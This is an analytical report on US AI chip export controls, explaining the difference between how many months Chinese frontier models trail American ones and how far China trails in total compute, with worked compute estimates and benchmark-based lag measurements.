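# Frontier capability lag and compute volume lag under AI chip export controls

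## The two lags and what the chip controls restrict

US export controls on AI chips require a government licence to ship the most powerful AI processors to China. The Commerce Department issued the first controls in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, so the US government has some say over who can build and run advanced AI.

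The loss to a rival that cannot buy the chips is harder to state, because test scores don't show how many chips a country has. Suppose a laboratory in the restricted country releases a model that scores as well as the leading American model on several tests. The laboratory may have put most of the good chips it could find into that one model, leaving few to serve it to users or to try out ideas for the next one. Other laboratories in the same country may have almost none. A country with the same scores and ten times as many chips could train several such models at once, serve them to hundreds of millions of people and still run large experiments.

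A country can be behind its rival in AI in two ways. The *frontier capability lag* is the time, measured in months, between one country's best model reaching a level of ability and the rival's best model reaching the same level. If an American model first reaches some score in January and a Chinese model first reaches it in August, the lag at that score is seven months. The *compute volume lag* is the shortfall in a country's total usable AI computing power relative to its rival's, usually expressed as a ratio, such as ten to one.

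Analysts can also convert the ratio into years, but only by assuming a growth rate. If the lagging country has a tenth of the leader's computing power and doubles it every year, it will reach the leader's current level in about 3.3 years (the base-2 logarithm of ten). If the leader also doubles its computing power every year, the ratio stays at ten.

### Training, inference and the units of compute

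A *training run* is the computation that produces a model. Its first and usually largest part, pretraining, builds the model's basic abilities from huge amounts of data. Post-training refines the model for particular kinds of task through feedback and practice. *Inference*, or serving, is running the finished model to answer requests or carry out work. A company pays for inference every time someone uses the model, not just once as with a training run, so a popular model can need far more chips in service than a rarely used one of the same size.

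*Compute* means processing power. People measure it either as work done or as hardware owned. The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40% of that peak, an assumed but realistic rate, would perform about 10^24 FLOP.

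The common unit for hardware is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the number of H100s that would match a mixed stock of chips in peak arithmetic speed. Three chips that are each a third as fast as an H100 count as one. This makes national totals comparable but somewhat overstates the weaker chips, because peak speed leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, how well thousands of chips exchange results, and the quality of the software that coordinates them. Three slow chips also draw more power and need more wiring than the H100 they replace.

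### Heim's argument: one product or a whole industry

Lennart Heim, who led the compute team at a technology policy centre of RAND, the American research institute, argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that export controls are less able to affect an individual training run than an entire ecosystem of companies, models and users. The article appeared in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 29 April 2025. Heim disagreed with the many people in Washington who that spring took the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory whose models came close to American ones on public tests, as a sign that the controls had failed.

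He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product that may be as good as anyone's, but it cannot make many units, and each unit costs more. A competitor with ten factories has lower unit costs because it spreads its fixed costs over a larger output, and it has spare lines for trying out new products.

Training the best models takes only a fraction of even American companies' compute, so a rival with much less compute can still match their largest training runs. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and uses 3 for its largest run, while the rival has 10. If the rival also uses 3, it has 7 units left for everything else, against the leader's 97. That is a gap of about fourteen to one, wider than the overall gap of ten to one. According to Heim, the shortage limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many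 models they can train at the same time and how widely they can deploy them. He added that it also limits what China can offer abroad, whether AI services or chips.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), as reprinted on 2 May, has a chart that puts the American share of total compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. That is a ratio of about 6.5, but the text gives the US "roughly 10 times more compute capacity", and the article does not reconcile the two figures. Either figure supports the argument, which requires only that the US have several times as much compute as China.

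Heim then compared AI systems to "virtual employees". A country with ten times the compute can put ten times as many of them to work in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research, and the benefits compound as those fields speed up. This argument is weaker than the factory comparison because it assumes that firms will find useful work for the extra capacity, and the article includes no data on whether they do.

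The article also opened with a forecast that China would likely match the capabilities of American models before the end of 2025. Later tests did not support this, but a capability lag of months alongside a severalfold gap in chips still fits the article's argument.

Heim thought a shortage of total compute could eventually hold back the flagship model as well, so the two lags might not stay separate. The largest training clusters had grown from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025, and he thought the controls "may eventually bite harder" if this continued. He estimated that a Chinese company might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and it would also face the power costs and engineering problems of running that many.

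### What each rule restricted

A Chinese company can get compute by buying American chips, using chips made in China or made abroad for Chinese designers, or renting chips in another country. The controls now address all three, after some reversals and several years of revisions to close gaps.

The United States restricted chipmaking tools before it restricted chips. RAND dates the American restriction on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, to 2018. The rule of 7 October 2022 then covered both tools and chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, summarises that rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as controls on advanced computing chips, semiconductor manufacturing items, and exports destined for supercomputers and chip production.

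The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. Heim blames this error in the rule's specification for enabling DeepSeek's rise. The bureau's second rule, published in October 2023, covered those chips by relying on measures of processing performance. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the rule has also required exporters to have a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since 17 November 2023, and that the bureau confirmed in May 2026 that this still held.

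In December 2024 US regulators returned to restricting chip production. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data. A Chinese manufacturer that can make good processors still can't assemble competitive AI chips without HBM. But according to RAND, word of the restriction had leaked in July, and by December Chinese firms had stockpiled enough HBM for the next few years.

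That autumn, it had also emerged that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, had made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, in breach of the controls. RAND estimates that these dies amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents, far more than the tens of thousands of units in typical smuggling estimates. In January 2025, the US government responded with stricter rules for chip foundries. That month it also issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the parameters of certain closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

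The administration also reversed its policy on individual chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under the performance limits. It was slow at arithmetic but had fast memory, which suits it to inference more than to pretraining. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that H20 sales to China would need a licence, which halted them. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. The H20 shows why the choice of lag matters to policy. A regulator has good reason to block such a chip to limit how many copies of a model China can run, but little reason if the only concern is which models China can pretrain. RAND also argues against the sales because chips of this kind help to produce reasoning abilities, which makes them useful for improving models as well as serving them.

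A larger concession followed on 15 January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The revision covers the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, along with equivalent and weaker chips. The bureau had previously reviewed applications to sell these chips to China with a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse. It now decides case by case. The conditions printed in the Federal Register include a cap on volume relative to American sales and a requirement that buyers screen out unauthorised remote users.

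### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best AI chips, but it appeared that they could lawfully rent them through *remote access*, which means using chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. Data centres in those countries sold computing time to Chinese companies.

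The Commerce Department closed most of this route with an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the public can still comment. It has been in force since 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "super intelligence" or "SI" with the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in earlier rules, because a presidential order changed the official term.

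It targets companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the bureau's list of countries under an American arms embargo. That list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give these companies direct or indirect access to a "significant volume" of computing power. If a data centre starts providing such access after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs the licence. The bureau decides applications case by case.

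Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, defines a significant volume as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 16,000 and the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the same number from the news site TechCrunch.

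That is a small cluster by current standards. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the amount of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A Chinese developer could still rent enough chips below the threshold for modest experiments, but hardly enough to train a flagship model. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several buildings, because data centres that share work over a network as one system count together. AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, notes that the text does not settle whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers of a data centre combined. A large operator with many small Chinese clients would need a licence only under the second reading.

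Data centres that already provided this volume of service before publication have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. VOA reported that the bureau confirmed the deadline, 17 February 2027, in guidance of 1 December. AnJie Broad stresses that operators must hold the licence by then, and that a pending application is not enough. The bureau says operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

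A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. It applies to data centres of any size, but exempts companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter files reports. The rule also narrows the ways foundries can show that a chip they make for certain foreign designers is outside the controls, and it repeals the unenforced framework of January 2025.

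Lawyers dispute how much of this is new. The bureau calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls" and, according to the National Law Review, maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited supplying chips for such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older advice from the bureau that providing computational capacity is a service outside the export regulations. The bureau had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, which is hard to explain if it already had the power to restrict it.

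### Which lag the officials named

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, gives only a procedural aim, to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries. The rule's opening summary gives the aim of undermining the ability of companies in countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", which on its own is an aim about capability. The background section also includes inference, describing the aim as denying computing power at a level sufficient for "training or running of advanced SI models". How much inference a country can do depends on its compute volume.

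The bureau does not say in either passage how many months behind it wants Chinese models to be, or what ratio of total compute it wants to preserve. It reasons from how advanced models could be used, saying they could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, or carry out cyber-espionage and disinformation. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also lists the disruption of military balances of power among the bureau's concerns. Some of these dangers could arise from an adversary having a single capable model, while others, such as a large and sustained cyber campaign, would depend more on how many copies the adversary can run.

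The H200 rule comes closer to setting a target for volume because it caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of that product's shipments to customers in the United States. But the cap applies to each product separately and leaves out the chips China makes and the compute it rents, so it cannot set the size of the gap in total compute.

The November rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shops and social media show their users, from needing a licence, on the grounds that they "do not pose the same national security threat". This exemption would make little sense if the bureau simply wanted to shrink China's total compute. But chips are partly interchangeable, so a Chinese internet company that runs its recommendations on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia can keep more of its chips at home free for training.

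## Theory: why a country with fewer chips can still train a leading model

A country that is short of chips can choose which uses to cut, because chips can be shifted from one use to another. AI developers need computing power for the final training runs that produce their released models, for experiments and other research, and for serving users. The final runs usually use the least computing power.

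The most detailed figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving. It estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, for example, it multiplied a cluster size of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Together, the final runs cost roughly $500 million, or 7% of total compute spending. Serving took about a quarter, and the other two thirds went to work such as experiments, basic research and generating synthetic training data.

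The totals are uncertain, because the documents included projections for the last months of the year and presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. But they allow a rough comparison. A rival with a tenth of OpenAI's compute could match all of those final runs with 70% of its own compute. It would then have about a thirtieth of OpenAI's compute left for experiments and serving.

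Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% of OpenAI's. In theory, a follower's share should be higher than a leader's, because the follower can see which ideas worked for the leader and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this theory, but Z.ai's share is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. The MiniMax estimate is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Shares of spending also understate the final runs' share of computation, because chips sit idle more often during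 experiments.

Serving has since taken a larger share of OpenAI's compute. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion for training and related research and $2.7 billion for serving.

### A worked example: Grok 4

The American company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after an exceptionally large training run. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but labels the figure "Speculative". An H100 working at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). At that rate, a run of this size would need about 160,000 H100s for 90 days.

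That is about 6% of China's chip stock, which is 2.8 million H100-equivalents by one estimate. Because the run lasts only a quarter of a year, it would use about 1.4% of the computing the stock could do in a year. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 114,000 chips running for 90 days, or 4% of the same stock. Both estimates rest on vague public statements by xAI, but even if the true figure were twice the higher one, the run would need only about 12% of the stock.

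The calculation assumes that a single owner holds all of a country's chips, but in practice several companies divide them. A Chinese company with a tenth of the national stock would have 280,000 H100-equivalents, and the run would use 57% of them for three months. A company with a twentieth would need all its chips for 103 days, leaving none for experiments or customers. American companies also divide their country's chips, but the total is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five American laboratories with the most compute together probably used less than half. A run of 160,000 H100s would have taken about 9% of OpenAI's compute at that date, and about 26% of the compute of xAI, now SpaceXAI, which had the least of the five.

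Utilisation of 40% may also be too high for China. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, which has slower data exchange. At 25%, the same run would need about 257,000 chips, which is 9% of the national stock and nearly all the chips owned by the company with a tenth of that stock. At 15%, it would need about 429,000.

Chips of different types are hard to combine in one training run. A developer splits a large model across thousands of chips that exchange results at every step, so the faster chips wait for the slowest. A stock of several generations of Nvidia and Huawei chips therefore can't support as large a run as its total suggests. The total also depends on which type of arithmetic one counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines the H100-equivalent by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform in theory, but two chips equal by this measure may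 perform differently in the 16-bit arithmetic that many training runs use.

So the national total is large enough for several runs of this size, but only a company with a large share of the chips could carry one out. The Chinese government could in principle make such a run more likely by directing chips to one developer at the expense of the others. A company can also use half as many chips for twice as long, but it then finishes its model three months later.

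### From a compute ratio to months

A compute gap can be converted into months if AI progress is steady. Let *g* be the factor by which the leader's effective training compute grows each year. Effective compute is the FLOP in a training run adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, so that a method that needs half as many operations for the same result counts double. Let *R* be the ratio between the leader's effective compute and the follower's, and suppose that both grow at the same rate. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown *R*-fold. This takes *T* years, where *g*^*T* = *R*, so

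*T* = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*).

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute means a lag of 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months, not counting better algorithms. Scharre (2024), in the Center for a New American Security study *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, reported that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every eight to nine months, which is a gain of 2.5 to 2.8 times a year. Rounding that up to threefold raises *g* to 15 and cuts the lag to about 10 months.

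| Ratio of training compute (*R*) | Lag if *g* = 5 | Lag if *g* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months |
| 20 | 22 months | 13 months |

Because the relation is logarithmic, tighter controls gain less and less time. At *g* = 15, widening the gap from tenfold to twentyfold adds only three months to the lag. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, which at *g* = 15 corresponds to a training compute gap of only about fivefold. This is compatible with a tenfold gap in total compute if the follower puts twice as large a share of its chips into its biggest runs as the leader does.

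These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. If the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, *g* in the formula must be the follower's growth rate, and *R* rises every year. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the follower's ninefold. A tenfold gap then means a lag of about 13 months today and 15 months a year from now. The formula also requires that the follower learn of every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does. If it learns six months late, the lag in the tenfold case rises from about 10 months to nearly 13. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, shortens the lag because the follower gets some of the leader's results without repeating the work.

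Progress isn't steady either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. A follower that copies such a jump soon after it happens can make up many months at once.

Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough test. Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model in July 2025, trained with an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 followed within two weeks, with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14 times as much. At *g* = 15, the formula converts that ratio to a lag of nearly twelve months. The measured lag was shorter. The Qwen model scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and OpenAI's o3, which scored slightly higher, had gone on sale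 only three months earlier. Counting from OpenAI's first preview of o3, the lag was seven months. With Grok 4 as the leader instead of GPT-5, the compute ratio is over 100 and the formula gives 21 months, even further from the measured lag.

Raw FLOP is part of the trouble, because it is a poor guide to effective compute. Grok 3 and DeepSeek's R1 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 with nearly the same score, though Grok 3 had used almost ninety times as many operations. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are also speculative. The formula is better for seeing how a lag responds to changes in the gap than for predicting the lag between two real models.

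### Who gains when training becomes more efficient

Better algorithms and cheaper chips help both leaders and followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to describe how this affects the gap between them. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f_h*(*i*) operations, where *f_h* depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce an AI model with performance *p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)), where *f_a* depends on the algorithms. Both functions improve over time.

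The improvement makes any given level of performance cheaper to reach (the *access effect*). Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. The improvement also lets the same money buy a better model (the *performance effect*). Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a middling company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large investor reaches some new ability first. After further efficiency gains the middling company reaches it too, and eventually so does the individual, but by then the large investor has reached a higher level.

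Efficiency gains that everyone shares therefore let more developers reach old abilities without removing the leader's advantage. The gap widens because leaders have raised their budgets much faster than others, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. They also increasingly keep their algorithmic discoveries to themselves.

The ratio-to-months formula gives the same result. Threefold algorithmic gains shorten the lag in the tenfold example from 17 months to 10, but the follower still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute on any given day. Each month of lag represents more progress when progress is faster. A shorter lag in months is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed or that the follower is gaining ground.

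In this model, export controls worsen *f_h* for one country, so its money buys fewer operations. In March 2024, Scharre projected that a country confined to chips below the control threshold would pay about ten times as much for a frontier training run by 2027, but that algorithmic progress would keep it only two to three years behind. The measured lag has been shorter. His forecast assumed "maximally effective" controls, but stockpiles, the slowed-down Nvidia chips and the dies that TSMC made for Huawei have made them less effective than that.

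The leader can lose its advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further spending could improve little on that. Followers catch up in such fields, but Pilz and colleagues note that a developer with more chips can still run more copies of its model, or faster ones, for example to defend computer networks against attack.

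In their basic model, each actor can use only the AI models it has trained. They point out that a follower can also steal a model, or download one whose developer has published its parameters. It then gets the capability without paying for the training run, but it still needs chips to run the model.

### When a shortage of chips holds back the best model

The capability lag can stay shorter than the compute volume lag only while the largest training run uses a small share of the follower's chips. Epoch AI's growth figures, updated in November 2026, suggest that this may not last. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year and a country's chip stock grew 2.5-fold, the share of the stock needed for one run would double every year. Starting from 6%, it would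 exceed 90% after four years. Developers can reduce the share needed by training for longer, but a country whose stock grows more slowly than the world's would reach the limit sooner.

The largest training runs could soon need more chips than a country with a stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents has. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated 1.5 million, more than half of that stock. A 90-day run on all of them at 40% utilisation would use about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than the country's whole stock.

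For a time the best models stopped following this trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that new post-training methods had made a smaller training run the better choice. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. From about September 2024, the techniques behind reasoning models let them cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques could match the performance of $200 million and $2 million with the old ones. This favoured developers with few chips, and it helps to explain how Chinese models kept up in 2025.

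Post-training could grow very fast while it used a hundredth of the compute budget. Once it is as large as pretraining, each further increase has to come out of the company's total supply of chips. The main post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. xAI said that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3, as Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, on the technology news site The Information. Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, that major gains in capability were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning.

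SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and pretraining took 67%. It projects that by late 2026 post-training will take 55% and pretraining 7%. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, cites these figures in ChinaTalk. The categories must include experiments as well as final training runs, because Epoch AI found that all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 took only 7% of its compute spending. The shares therefore can't be compared directly with the old ratio of 100 to one, which describes the final training of a single model.

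Reinforcement learning needs many chips because most of the work is inference. The model has to generate each attempt before it can be scored, and chips run well below their peak speed during generation. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP were reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the other half pretraining at 25%, finishing the run in 90 days would take about 450,000 H100s, or 16% of a stock of 2.8 million.

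Separate groups of chips can generate the attempts without exchanging data at every step, which helps somewhat if a country has a mixed stock. Chips such as the H20 are well suited to generating attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the total number of chips more important and a single uniform cluster somewhat less important.

A shortage of chips for experiments can also hold back the flagship model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because the tests would have taken more time or compute than it could spare. If OpenAI faced this limit, a company with a tenth of its compute faces a tighter one. But a follower doesn't have to make every discovery itself. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead with a new method and the others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. As long as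 copying is quick, a lack of experiments delays the follower by some months each time. The delay would grow if leaders became better at keeping their methods secret.

The compute available per question also affects how capable a model is. Reasoning models tend to give better answers to hard questions when they write more intermediate steps, and each step uses compute. If a good answer takes thirty times as much text as a quick one, the same chips can answer only a thirtieth as many questions. A developer with few chips can generate long answers for a benchmark of a few hundred problems but may have to give its millions of users short ones. The capability lag on the benchmark would then be shorter than the lag in the service people use.

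Counts in H100-equivalents may understate this difference. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This implies that newer chips have improved faster at running agents than at arithmetic, so a country that must keep using older chips falls further behind in running agents than its H100-equivalent count indicates.

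Serving customers and training models often compete for the same machines. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic schedules training around its customers' peak hours to save money. A company with fewer chips faces a harder choice between turning customers away and delaying its next model. If it turns customers away, it has less money for later training runs, unless a rich parent company or the state makes up the difference.

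## Benchmark evidence: how many months behind the best Chinese models are

Most of the broad measurements made in 2026 put the lag of the best Chinese models between four and eight months, but the same model can look two months behind on one set of tests and eight on another. The measured lag is shorter than the formula in the previous section implies, which is about ten to seventeen months for a country with a tenth of the leader's training compute.

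### How a score becomes a number of months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To convert a gap in scores into months, an analyst finds when an American model first matched the Chinese model's current score and counts the months since then. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The frontier capability lag is this gap measured on the day the Chinese model is released. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese models will need to reach today's best American score, so it is always a forecast.

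The lag in months can mean how long ago American models passed the present Chinese level, or how long Chinese models will take to reach the present American level. The two differ when the countries progress at different speeds. Suppose the best Chinese model scores 60 points below the best American one, and the top American score rises by 10 points a month while the top Chinese score rises by 6. The first lag is then six months and the second is ten.

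Two models almost never have the same score, so the analyst also has to choose a reference model. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But GPT-5, released more than eight months before Kimi K2.6, scored only 1.6 points lower. Epoch AI's error interval for Kimi K2.6, about 148 to 159, is wider than the gap between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

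An alternative is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This makes the result less sensitive to the exact timing of individual releases. But a real change of pace stays hidden until several more models confirm it, and the result depends on where the analyst starts the line.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed official measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five domains and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

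| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
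| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 79% | 63% | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| All | Estimated score | 800 ± 28 | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 |

DeepSeek V4 is close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and science but far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hard hacking puzzles, and DeepSeek's score is estimated from a subset of them. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles about abstract rules, and CAISI used a set that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish. CAISI describes PortBench and this ARC-AGI-2 set as held-out and uncontaminated, meaning that developers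 should not have been able to train on the questions, although a few third parties may have seen the ARC puzzles.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it serves to compare students and exam questions on one scale. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

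A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving the five domains equal weight. It then scaled the values so that each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task.

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 multiplies its odds of solving a task by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance; if DeepSeek V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 58% chance. On an easy task that DeepSeek V4 solves 95% of the time, the two models are nearly indistinguishable, which is why their scores on the mathematics tests differ so little. The factor of 12.5 applies to individual tasks, not to benchmark averages, because any benchmark includes tasks that both models solve or both fail. On the hacking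 puzzles, GPT-5.5's overall odds are only about five times as high.

CAISI bases its eight-month figure on release dates. DeepSeek V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The gap in points would be a poor guide to the lag in months, because American progress was uneven. The best score in CAISI's table rose by 261 points in the eleven weeks between Opus 4.6 in early February and GPT-5.5 in late April. A Chinese model that matched Opus 4.6 in late April would have been less than three months behind, but its deficit in points would still have been more than half of DeepSeek V4's.

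The match with GPT-5 depends heavily on the tests where DeepSeek V4 did badly. When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, it listed GPT-5 at 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA and 92% on two of the mathematics tests. DeepSeek V4 scored higher on all four. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two rounds, but if it did not, the cyber, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 results must be bringing DeepSeek V4 down to GPT-5's level.

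### Chosen tests, unreported tests and objections to CAISI

DeepSeek's own technical report made the lag look much shorter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found V4 weakest on tests DeepSeek had not reported, so both sets of scores can be accurate. When CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond, which DeepSeek had reported, it got the same result.

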